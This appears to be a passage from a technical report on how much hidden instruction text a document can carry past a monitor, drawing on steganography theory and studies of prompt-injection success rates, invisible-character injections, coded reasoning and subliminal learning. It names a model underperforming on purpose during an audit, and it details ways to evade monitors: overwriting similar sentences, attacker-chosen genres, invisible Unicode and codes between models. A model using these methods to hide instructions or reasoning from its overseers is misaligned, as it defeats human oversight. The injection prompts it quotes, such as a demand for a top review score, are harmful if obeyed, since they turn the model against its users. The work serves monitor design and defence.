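These schemes guarantee only that the text matches ordinary output from the same model, not that it matches text written by people. If model-written pages differ from clean ones by a small divergence c at each position, the total over n positions is n·c, so the monitor's evidence grows in proportion to length, whatever the payload. But that evidence shows only that a model wrote the page, which is of little use if many innocent pages also come from models. Like matrix embedding, these schemes need a receiver that runs a decoder.

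An attacker who wants to plant ordinary sentences gets a simpler advantage from writing the cover, because they can choose its genre. Commands made up 5% of the sentences in the clean reports of the earlier example, but they might make up half of an installation guide. A monitor that counts commands would not flag an attacker's guide for containing that many, so the attacker's instructions could fill a constant share of the guide, however long it was. The scam site that Zscaler described posed as software documentation, where readers expect instructions.

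A monitor's designer can look into which case applies by asking who supplies the text around a possible instruction. If an outsider supplies the whole document, it is safest to assume linear growth. The designer can also train a classifier to tell clean documents from a model's imitations of them. If the classifier's accuracy stays near chance even on long documents, the attacker can probably sample well enough to escape that kind of monitor.

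### Who chooses the positions

The derivation assumes the attacker replaces every position with the same probability, whatever is already there. Craver and Yu dropped this restriction in 2010. Their sender first selects a subset of the cover whose statistics already match those of altered content, then hides the message only there. Such a subset can make up a constant share of the cover, so the payload grows linearly with the cover's length. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014), in *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*, point out that the sender needs only an empirical model of the cover, but must be able to replace parts of it. Someone with permission to edit a file can do this, but a radio transmitter can't, because it can only add a signal to the warden's noise.

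In a report of 10,000 sentences with 500 commands, an attacker who scatters new commands at random can safely add four or five. An attacker who overwrites existing commands leaves the count at 500, and could replace all of them. In a million sentences with the same share of commands, the first attacker can add 46 and the second could replace 50,000. The larger numbers hold only against a monitor that only counts commands. If the monitor also considers what each command is about, the replacements have to match the originals in subject, so the attacker can overwrite fewer of them. That smaller number still grows in proportion to the length of the report, as long as a fixed share of the clean sentences resembles the attacker's commands. If no clean sentences resemble them, the attacker has nothing suitable to overwrite.

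Choosing among whole documents has a weaker effect. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) cautions that the law is not usable as it stands, because a uniform image is much less secure than a richly textured one of the same size. For text, the equivalent of texture is again the share of commands. A document in which half the sentences are commands (I = 1) can safely take about 4.4 times as many inserted commands as one of equal length in which 5% are (I = 19). The payload still grows as √n within each kind of document, so an attacker who picks the cover but inserts at random improves only the constant.

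Edit permissions usually show which case applies. An outsider who submits a product review or a form entry can write in one place and cannot remove anything. On a wiki page or in a shared document, the outsider can overwrite existing sentences, so the law's limit is too low.

### What the monitor knows about clean content

The derivation assumes the monitor knows p exactly. A real monitor estimates it from examples, and clean sources differ from one another. Che and colleagues analysed this kind of uncertainty for a channel that flips bits at random, on which the warden Willie receives a noisier signal than Bob. When everyone knows the flip rate, Alice can hide on the order of √n bits. When they know in advance only that the rate lies within an interval, she can hide a number proportional to n, because her signal looks like an innocent channel with a slightly higher flip rate. Listening longer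 doesn't help Willie, because he measures the actual rate more precisely but still can't tell what it would have been without Alice.

Suppose the share of commands in clean reports varies uniformly between 4% and 6% across sources, and the attacker adds 0.2 percentage points. The share in altered reports then ranges from 4.2% to 6.2%. Nine-tenths of that range lies within the clean range, so the total variation distance V is at most 0.1 at any length. The attacker can therefore add 20 commands to 10,000 sentences, or 2,000 to a million. With p known exactly, the limit for a million sentences was 46.

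The monitor can recover the difference by learning each source's habits. Sobers and colleagues describe earlier work in which Willie measures the noise during quiet periods, which limits Alice to order √n again. For documents, a source's earlier clean reports serve as the quiet periods. Sobers and colleagues restore linear growth by adding a jammer that changes its power at random from one time slot to the next. Willie then learns too little from other slots about the one he is judging, and they prove that the result holds against any detector. An author whose share of commands varies widely from report to report unintentionally protects an attacker in the same way.

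Clean data can show whether the square root law fits. If each sentence is independently a command with fixed probability p, the share of commands in a report of n sentences has variance p(1 − p)/n, which falls towards zero as reports get longer. If p varies between sources, the variance levels off above zero. In the example with shares between 4% and 6%, the variation between sources overtakes the chance variation at about 1,400 sentences. The square root law is a fair guide for reports well below that length. For reports well above it, the amount of instruction that can be hidden grows close to linearly with length.

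The monitor's uncertainty about when or where the attacker acts helps the attacker much less. Bash and colleagues divide time into T slots of n symbols and let Alice transmit in one secret slot. She can then send on the order of √(n·log T) bits instead of √n, up to a ceiling proportional to n. Willie has to examine every slot and react to the loudest. The loudest of many slots that contain only noise is louder than a typical one, so he needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. He doesn't need to know where the slots begin. If he cuts the recording into blocks of n symbols, Alice's transmission touches at most two of them, so one block contains at least half of the transmission's energy.

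The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the gain when a monitor scores windows of 10,000 positions, with I = 1 and a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole collection. With one window, the monitor has an even chance of catching 233 alterations. This number rises to 372 with a hundred windows and 475 with ten thousand. Bash and colleagues knew of no work on the equivalent problem in steganography, where one of T covers is altered, but expected their result to extend to it. An attacker who can use every slot does better by spreading the payload, because the total then grows as √(n·T).

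Monitors can also know more than the derivation assumes. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, study a faint signal superimposed on public transmissions. They give Willie the protocol, the timing, calibration data and everything else he could physically obtain, apart from the message and any secret key. Willie estimates the public part, subtracts it and tests the remainder. With no hidden signal, the remainder has variance σ₀² = σ_W² + σ_e², the noise of his receiver plus the error of his estimate. If the divergence may be at most δ, the largest payload is approximately

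√n · σ₀²·√δ / (σ_B²·ln 2) bits,

where σ_B² is the noise of Bob's receiver. Side information therefore reduces the constant and leaves √n in place. With δ = 0.02, which keeps V at or below 0.1, and equally noisy receivers, Alice can send about 204 bits in a million uses if Willie subtracts the public part perfectly. She can send twice as many if his error is as large as his receiver noise. If the remainder is noisier at some times than at others, she should put more of her power there. The proof requires a Gaussian remainder whose variance Willie knows, so it excludes the lasting uncertainty that leads to linear growth.

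A document has no receiver noise, so a monitor with an earlier clean copy can subtract that copy exactly, leaving only the revisions as cover. If colleagues legitimately rewrite 100 sentences of a 10,000-sentence manual, an attacker has to hide commands among those 100. Assuming that 5% of the revised sentences are commands, as in the rest of the manual, the number of commands the attacker can safely insert falls from between four and five to less than 0.5.

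### When nobody can say what clean content is

All these results compare altered content with a clean distribution. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that no clean distribution is available for the reasoning that language models write before they answer. To collect clean examples, a researcher would already need to know which pieces of reasoning contain hidden content. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so a distribution estimated from one model may not fit another. Strange wording is an unreliable sign of hidden content, because hidden content can look normal and training can produce strange but harmless text.

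Anwar and colleagues instead define hidden content by what it enables a reader to do. They compare two readers of the same text. The receiver may know the code, while the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. An auditor gives both a task with known answers, such as predicting the result of a series of coin flips, and measures how much the text improves each one's accuracy. If the receiver gains I_rec and the sentinel gains I_sen, the steganographic gap is I_rec − I_sen. The normalised gap,

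1 − I_sen / I_rec,

is the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel cannot get. Strictly, each gain should be the best that any reader of that type could achieve, and in practice the researchers estimate it by prompting.

The older theory is a special case. Suppose the task is to decide whether a text is clean or altered, with even odds, and the receiver always knows the answer. The text then raises the receiver's accuracy from ½ to 1. The best possible sentinel reaches (1 + V)/2, a gain of V/2, so the normalised gap is 1 − V. This gap is 1 for perfect steganography and 0 when detection is certain.

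For other tasks, the gap has no fixed relationship to the size of the payload. One hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles a decision, while a long hidden message that is irrelevant to the task produces none. A designer therefore has to measure the gap for each use.

Current models have limited ability to hide their reasoning, so the experiments mostly use codes that the researchers supplied. In one experiment, they applied a simple letter-substitution cipher to a growing share of the words that the sentinel read, while the receiver read the original. With the same 14-billion-parameter model in both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 for plain text to 1 for fully enciphered text. In another, they trained models to track coin flips in code words. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a second could also use "East" and "West". The gap between the second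 model and a sentinel with no code words was 0.92. It fell to 0.29 when the first model was the sentinel, even though that model had never learned two of the four words.

The result depends heavily on the sentinel and the task. Lightly enciphered reasoning sometimes helped a weaker sentinel more than the receiver, because the sentinel needed the help more, and this made the gap negative. Sentinels with more time to reason worked out the code words more often, and their gaps shrank. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to solve mathematical problems, because the cipher left numerals intact. On the same texts, the gap rose sharply when the task was to spot remarks showing that a model had recognised it was being tested.

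The most relevant experiment for prompt injection involves loan applications. The researchers trained a model to summarise each application and then decide on it from the summary. In the biased training data, English applicants always failed and Welsh applicants always succeeded. The model learned to convey the outcome through a negative or positive tone, without naming the nationality. But the untrained sentinel predicted the decisions as accurately as the receiver did (88%), so there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues call such a code public, because any capable model can read it.

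A prompt injection in plain words is public in the same sense, so its gap would be near zero even if the attack did great damage. The measure suits coded payloads, such as messages between cooperating models. Its method is more widely useful, because an operator can run the reading model in a sandbox with and without a document and compare the model's behavior. This works only if the operator can replay the document safely and the document's effects appear during the test.

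Anwar and colleagues prove that this approach has blind spots. For any finite list of test tasks, they construct a payload that produces no gap on those tasks but a positive gap on another. They also construct a payload that is useless during the audit and becomes useful only when the receiver learns a further fact in deployment. A receiver that suspects an audit could also underperform on purpose.

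### Matching the law to the source

The table gives the fastest growth that these results allow an attacker. Payload here means altered positions, and an unskilled attacker may manage far less. These limits matter only if outsiders can get content into the system. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) calls the need to deliver the altered cover the most serious drawback of steganography for covert communication. That need gives defenders a reason to restrict who can write to a source.

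| Data | What the attacker controls | Growth of the safe payload | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited file, no earlier copy | Some insertions in another person's text | √n | Freedom to overwrite similar sentences makes it linear |
| Edited file, clean earlier copy available | Part of a revision | Square root of the revision's length | If nobody else edited the file, every change is visible |
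| Attacker-written web page | The whole page, including its genre | Proportional to n | A poor imitation of clean pages gives the monitor more evidence as n grows |
| Email from a stranger | The whole message | Proportional to n | Short messages keep the total small |
| Email from a hijacked familiar account | The whole message, against a known history | √n if the owner's style is steady and the attacker cannot imitate it | A variable style or a good imitation makes it linear |
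| Shared feed of N items, scored together | Some of the items | √N in total, for imperfect hiding | Drift in the clean items makes it linear |
| Shared feed, each item scored alone | Some of the items | Proportional to the number of items the attacker can post | Pooling the scores brings back √N if the clean items are stable |
| Reasoning written by a model | Whatever the model can encode | No known law | A sentinel and a well-chosen task allow direct measurement |

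## Working out how much text an instruction needs

The growth laws describe how quickly the room for hidden text grows with the cover. Whether an instruction fits also depends on how much text it needs, and the prisoners' letters are a poor guide to that. Without a shared key, the planted text itself has to make clear what the model should do. Alice can use any extra room to tell Bob more, but an author who wants a high rating needs one sentence, however long the paper is.

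### A receiver without a key

If the monitor is a second copy of the reading model, it can in principle interpret whatever the first copy can. It may even have an advantage, because the operator can tell it to search for instructions, whereas the reading model's task is to write a summary. The operator can also tell the monitor what the user asked for, which the attacker may not know.

The argument concerns whether a monitor can interpret an instruction, but a monitor can do so and still not flag it. For example, it may classify a request to update a supplier's bank details as ordinary business email. The instruction then escapes detection because it looks legitimate, even though the monitor can read it. The argument also assumes that the monitor receives the same input as the reading model and is equally capable, and either assumption can fail in practice.

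### Different views of one file

A person, a browser and a language model can each get different text from the same file. The crudest example is white text on a white background, which a model can read but a person can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, also includes layout control characters that are normally invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and found that 130 had no visible effect in any of the three. Other programs may display some of those 130.

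*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models obey instructions written in invisible characters. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The study used two encodings and five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It varied whether the models had a tool for running Python code and whether the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) explained the encoding. With neither aid, the models complied at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, they complied 0 to 11% of the time. With both, compliance reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

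The explanation works as a key, but an outsider who controls only the document can't put it in the system prompt. If they put it in the document instead, the monitor can read it too. All five models have successors, which may decode such text unprompted more often.

The results also depended on which company made the model. With the tool and an explanation, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in one encoding and almost none in the other, while Claude Opus 4 followed all of the instructions in the second encoding. A monitor from one company may therefore be unable to read instructions that another company's model follows.

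A monitor can notice these characters without decoding them. One encoding uses eight invisible characters for each letter, so a 12-character instruction becomes 96 invisible characters. Ordinary English prose contains hardly any of them, which makes the Fisher information I very large. However, some have legitimate uses in Indic scripts and emoji, and Graves warns that deleting them all would damage harmless text.

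### A monitor weaker than the reading model

A monitor has to inspect everything, so operators have a reason to choose a small, cheap one. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* how much two models can differ on the same text. They had three models hide short messages in 7,200 innocent-looking answers and then decode them. Each model received one of six encoding rules, some of which didn't specify how the code should appear in the text. When told to use binary code, Gemini-3.5-Flash often represented it through the lengths of successive words.

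The researchers gave all three models the original rule and 158 texts with this pattern. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. All three read nearly every message that appeared openly in Base64 or hexadecimal, two standard ways of writing data as letters and digits.

Gemini had written 153 of the 158 texts, so the result reflects familiarity as well as ability. In a follow-up on 72 of Gemini's texts, covering several patterns, the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. Claude's successes rose from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30, which suggests that the other models had mainly lacked the method. Gemini's score probably includes some guessing. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the changed one four times.

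An operator can therefore make up for some of a monitor's weakness by telling it which methods to look for, though an attacker may use an unlisted one. These tests also favor the attacker because the testers asked the models to decode, whereas in an attack, a model reading the data would have to notice the code, solve it and obey the result without being asked. Anwar and colleagues, summarizing work from 2025, report that models could reason in simple codes when instructed to, but did worse as the task became more complex.

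Ciphers show how fast the limits on what models can decode are moving. *Rashid* (2026) asked a model to decode Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French text encrypted with an unknown letter-substitution cipher. The model consistently guessed that the text was in English, and its output had almost nothing in common with the original. In October 2026 AFP reported that people had used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. These people could choose which ciphers to try and could help the models, so the two results are not directly comparable. But a monitor that matches the reading model today may fall behind if the operator upgrades only the reading model.

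### Signals between related models

The most puzzling exception is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on these answers. In some cases, when asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than before, although the lists never mention animals.

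Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain this. If the student and teacher started from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. For example, with a squared-error loss, let the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let J be the matrix that converts small parameter changes into output changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·Δ, and a training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of Jᵀ·J·Δ. The component along Δ is proportional to |J·Δ|², which is never negative, whatever the data are about. If the two models have unrelated parameters, Δ is not small and the argument fails.

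A student therefore picks up a hidden trait mostly when it shares parameters with its teacher. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), skill at counting letters passed to a student built on the teacher's model, but a student built on a different model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

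A teacher model can pass a preference to a student with a different architecture, but the effect is much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and counted those whose preference exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Training data in ordinary language seems to transfer traits between model families more easily than training data made of numbers does, according to the studies reviewed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

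Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues report that it disappears when they train all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on (a LoRA), but Tang and colleagues found it under full training in a much smaller model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found the effect nearly absent in one of the models it tested. The effect can also depend on context. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the same prompt but in 13% with no system prompt, close to the 9% of an untrained model.

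A monitor with access to the same model can often recover the hidden trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the internal input that best explained a set of number lists, then asked the model to describe that input. The description named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A different model, GPT-5.4-mini, never named the animal when they had it propose descriptions from examples and scores. Egan and colleagues recover the trait without first guessing what it is, by comparing the weight changes that several datasets from one teacher cause and looking for the change they have in common.

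Counting how often each number appears may also work in some cases. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that copied only the teacher's number frequencies. These lists retained 40 to 92% of the effect in their Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. A monitor that knew the original model's usual frequencies could look for deviations from them.

For prompt injection, the more important limit is that subliminal learning changes a model's weights, and reading a document does not. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) prompted models to love a particular number, without training them, and measured how likely they were to name each of 18 animals. Velmurugan then tested whether the numbers that made a model more likely to name an animal were also the numbers it favoured when told to love that animal. The average correlation was 0.11 in a Llama model with 8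 billion parameters and 0.08 in one with 70 billion, so the link accounts for about 1% of the variation. Two Qwen models showed no positive link. A page of numbers is therefore a weak way to instruct a model that only reads it. The risk is greater if the operator later trains a model on the collected pages.

### The size of a request

A plain request to a stranger takes more bits than a coded message to an accomplice. "Please give this paper a score of 9 out of 9." has 11 words and 45 characters. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The figure is low because a reader can often guess what comes next. At these rates, the sentence contains about 27 to 59 bits (45 × 0.6 to 45 × 1.3). This range is rough, since Shannon considered only letters and spaces.

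If Alice and Bob had agreed that her letter would convey a rating from 1 to 9, she would need only log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. With matrix embedding, she could send four bits by changing at most one of 15 positions. Without a shared key, the sentence also has to convey that somebody wants a rating, and for what, so it holds about 9 to 18 times as many bits as the choice of rating. The sentence is about 12 tokens long if each word, number and full stop counts as one.

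Counting alone doesn't rule out a shorter instruction of just one token, because a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 has more than enough possible values to distinguish nine ratings. The attacker would still have to find a token that has the desired effect.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) reports an early measurement of how much input it takes to control a model's output. Fort altered a model's activations, the internal numbers it converts each token into, and searched for changes that forced a randomly chosen continuation. In the Pythia models, determining one bit of output took about 16 to 25 bits of input. But an outsider can usually change only the text. When Fort instead replaced tokens in the input text of one small model, forcing one random token took about 12 replacements and forcing four took about 33, or roughly eight per forced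 token.

At eight input bits per output bit, choosing one of nine ratings would take about 26 bits, less than two tokens. This figure is not a usable estimate of how much text an instruction needs, because Fort's inputs came from a search with access to the model's probabilities and forced random tokens that the model had no other reason to produce. An instruction works differently, because the model has learned to follow requests. Fort's ratios resemble the ratios of 9 to 18 for the sentence only by coincidence.

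Newer work has turned the link between input and output length into theorems. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove that prompts of m tokens can produce at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(d·m)

different outputs. Here d is the number of activations per token, r limits their size, and ε is the smallest difference that the model can register. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so the length up to which prompts can force every possible text grows at most linearly with m. In experiments, the bound was within a factor of ten of what the models could do.

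Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study prompts made of ordinary tokens. They find that if a model can't solve a long task unaided, a much shorter prompt is very unlikely to enable it to. They advise keeping a prompt's length proportional to the answer's. They also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. A monitor's designer therefore can't count on calculating the shortest effective instruction, and has to measure how the reading model responds to different amounts of instruction text.

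The limits on length apply to outputs that the prompt has to specify in detail. An attacker who wants particular sentences in a review has to supply their content, while one who wants only a favourable review can leave the writing to the model. The instruction therefore has to be longer when the attacker wants to dictate more, but not when the paper being reviewed is longer.

### Running the law backwards

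With I = 1, the square root law allowed 0.2·√n altered tokens while keeping the sum of the monitor's error rates at 0.9 or above. To find the cover that an instruction of k tokens needs, set k = 0.2·√n and solve for n:

n = 25·k².

When I = 1, 12 altered tokens need a cover of 3,600 tokens and 24 need 14,400, so doubling the instruction's length quadruples the cover needed. In general, k altered tokens need a cover of 25·I·k² tokens. The table includes I = 19, the value for commands in the earlier reports, to show how much the cover length depends on I. In the table, each word of the manuscript prompts counts as one token.

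| Instruction | Altered tokens | Cover if I = 1 | Cover if I = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest manuscript prompt | 9 | 2,025 | 38,475 |
| The request for a score | 12 | 3,600 | 68,400 |
| A request twice as long | 24 | 14,400 | 273,600 |
| Longest manuscript prompt | 140 | 490,000 | 9,310,000 |

With I = 1, a 500-token email has room for four or five altered tokens, which is too few for the request. An 8,000-token paper has room for about 18.

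These figures illustrate the law but don't bound real attacks. They assume that the attacker scatters the altered tokens at random and that a reader without a key can still understand them. Twelve tokens scattered through 3,600 would be about 300 tokens apart, and a model that read "score" on one page and "9" on the next would have no cue to connect them. To be readable, the instruction has to stay mostly in one piece, which makes it much easier to detect.

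Suppose one in ten clean tokens has some trait, independently of its neighbours, and every token of the instruction has it. Scattering a twelve-token instruction through a 3,600-token document raises the expected number of tokens with the trait from 360 to about 371, but the number varies by chance with a standard deviation of 18. The best monitor that sees only this trait catches about 4% of such documents at a 1% false positive rate. If the twelve tokens are in a row, they form a run that has a one-in-a-trillion probability of occurring by chance at any given place. A monitor that looks for such runs would catch every document containing the instruction, with almost no false alarms. In real text, similar tokens cluster together, so a run would be weaker evidence, but it would still help a monitor detect a readable instruction in a way that it couldn't detect scattered tokens.

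The figures can also make the monitor's task look easier than it is, because an attacker who writes the whole page or overwrites similar sentences may need much less cover text.

As the cover gets longer, the share of it that an instruction of fixed length takes up falls as k/n, faster than the safe share, which falls as 1/√n. With I = 1, the 12-token request makes up 1.3% of a 900-token cover, twice the safe share of 0.67%. At 3,600 tokens, both shares are 0.33%. At a million tokens, the request makes up 0.0012% and the safe share is 0.02%, enough for 16 copies. The square root law limits how densely an attacker can hide text, but for any finite I, a long enough cover has room for any instruction of fixed length, though a higher I requires a longer cover.

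## Measuring how the reading model responds to the dose

To find out how much instruction it takes to change the reading model's behavior, a tester can add different doses to similar documents, leave some without any, and plot the attack success rate against the dose. The attack success rate is the share of injected documents on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the curve rises with the dose, limiting the dose limits the harm, but if it is flat and high, even the smallest dose tested often works.

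### Designing the test

The tester first needs a definition of success that a program can check. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests injections in four kinds of long document and defines a success rule for each. In paper review, for example, the default attack succeeds if the model rates the paper 8 or 9 on a scale of 1 to 9.

The next step is to make a version of every document at each dose, keeping the model, task, wording and position the same. Each document also needs a run without the injection, because a model sometimes does what the attacker wants anyway. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o approved 27% of code changes that contained no injection. It also approved 27% of those with the simplest injection, which therefore had no measurable effect. If b is the baseline and s the success rate, the injection changed the outcome in roughly

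(s − b) / (1 − b)

of the cases that would otherwise have gone against the attacker. The most persuasive injection had a success rate of 89% on the same task, which gives 85%. The formula assumes that an injection never puts the model off an approval it would have given anyway.

Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, handle the baseline differently. They tested Laya, a decision encoder, which reads a text, a question and a list of named options and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. They count only the items that Laya answers correctly when the text is unaltered, so the baseline is zero. But even adding 100 words of harmless office boilerplate made Laya lose about 17% of its right answers, so a tester who adds instruction text also needs a control with the same amount of neutral text.

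Every success rate should come with an interval, and the Wilson interval is a good choice because it works for small samples and for rates near zero. For an observed rate p in n trials, it runs between the two values of

( p + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, ran 20 trials per condition. Twelve successes in 20 give an interval of 39 to 78%, and no successes give 0 to 16%. When there are no successes, the upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), so it takes about 380 trials without a single success to put the rate below 1%.

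Telling two doses apart can take even more. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each dose needs about

7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. Rashidi calculates that 28 trials per condition would have been enough to distinguish 60% from 25%. The study's 20 fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). Distinguishing 60% from 50% would take about 385.

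The instruction's share of the text is hard to vary on its own, because changing it means changing the length of the instruction or the cover. A tester can separate these effects by trying every combination of several instruction and cover lengths, such as instructions of 12, 24 and 48 tokens in covers of 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 tokens. In three of these nine combinations, the instruction is 1% as long as the cover. If success depends on the share, those three should give similar results. If it depends on the number of instruction tokens, each instruction should work equally well in all three covers.

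Other doses bring their own side effects:

| What the tester varies | What changes with it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the instruction | Wording and persuasiveness | Several wordings at each length |
| Length of the cover | Share of the text, and perhaps the answer to a clean document | A run without the injection at every length |
| Number of copies | Total length | One copy plus neutral filler |
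| Position or step in a task | Whether the model reads the instruction at all | A log of what the model read |
| File format | Total length, and whether the instruction survives conversion | A search of the converted text |

### Clean text around a fixed instruction

If a longer cover diluted an instruction's effect, attackers would gain less from the extra room the square root law gives them. Liu and colleagues tested whether length has this effect in paper review. They gave the model a paper's abstract, the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper, and kept the injection the same. Their default injection is a message written as if it came from someone in authority, such as the conference's organisers.

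They ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no defence and with several different defences. One defence, PromptLocate, tries to find and delete the injected passage before the model processes the document. Another, MetaSecAlign 8B, is a version of the same Llama model trained to resist injections.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
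| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

Without a defence, the curve is high and nearly flat, so the extra text didn't protect the model. The extra text also weakened the two defences that had worked on abstracts. Attacks on MetaSecAlign 8B succeeded at most 1% of the time on three older benchmarks with short inputs, so an operator relying on those results would have badly underestimated the risk for long papers.

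The size of the increase is uncertain. The full-paper figures are identical to the averages over all four kinds of document in the study's main results. For paper review alone, those results give 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B. If the full-paper figures are such averages, they mix tasks and understate how much success rose on papers. But MetaSecAlign 8B gave 15% of full papers a top rating with no injection, so part of its increase may come from a higher baseline. Still, its increase is far larger than sampling error in 100 papers could explain.

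Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may dilute the signal a defence responds to, or may change how strongly the injection's position and the user's request affect the model. They say their data can't separate these explanations. A tester could investigate by adding clean text only before the injection in one set of runs and only after it in another.

More recent models were also vulnerable. Averaged over the four tasks, the authority message succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B, against baselines of 8% and 10%. But *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on coding, office workflows and other tasks that use tools, and there GPT-5.6 looks almost immune. When it read the paper's fixed injection, GPT-5.6 carried it out at most 0.6% of the time in any of the three settings. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did so at most 2.6% of the time,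 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 19% and 67%.

The attackers' goals may explain much of the gap for GPT-5.6. Raising a paper's score is a small change to work the model is already doing, whereas many of the injections in the agent study asked for an unrelated and plainly harmful action, such as copying a password file. The wording also differed, which can matter a lot. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write injections for GPT-4o, then used it against GPT-5.4 without further training. Its injections succeeded in a third of 30 test cases, while three standard wordings failed every time, even when inserted in the same places. So a near-zero success rate for one wording is weak evidence that a model is safe.

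### Longer instructions and stronger wording

The injections that Liu and colleagues used for paper review range from a plain sentence of 11 words to an authority message of about 130. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the plain sentence succeeded on all 100 papers, so a longer injection could not do better. On GPT-4o, the plain sentence succeeded 48% of the time. A 20-word version that also told the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded 56% of the time, and the authority message succeeded 82% of the time. In résumé screening, the corresponding GPT-4o rates were 12%, 18% and 76%.

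The longest message also uses a different tactic, so length may not explain the apparent dose-response curve in these figures. The message may succeed because it claims authority, and a shorter claim might work as well. Rashidi varied the framing while keeping the requested action the same. Against GPT-4o-mini, a neutral request succeeded in 25% of trials, an appeal to helpfulness in 55%, a claim of authority in 60% and an instruction to adopt a new role in 75%. With 20 trials each, no framing differed significantly from the claim of authority, but the range is wide enough that wording seems worth varying separately from length.

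The plain sentence also shows that the smallest effective dose for an undefended 8-billion-parameter model reviewing papers is at most 11 words. That is fewer than the about 18 scattered tokens that the square root law allows in an 8,000-token paper when I = 1.

### Position in the document

An instruction near the end of a document often works better than the same instruction near the beginning. In code review, Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 53% at the front, 85% in the middle and 87% at the end. With 100 documents, the confidence intervals for the front and end are about 43 to 63% and 79 to 92%, so the difference is clear. In email summaries, success rose only from 62% to 70%, and the intervals overlap. In résumé screening, success was 100% in every position, so that task can't show whether position matters.

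Guo and colleagues also found that instructions worked best at the end in all three of their settings. In the tool-use tests with GPT-4o, the success rate was 39.5% at the start of a file or message and 51.2% at the end. In the coding tests with GPT-5.4, the difference was small, with 12.6% at the start and 13.0% at the end. They note that the pattern fits a recency effect, since an instruction at the end is closer to the model's next action.

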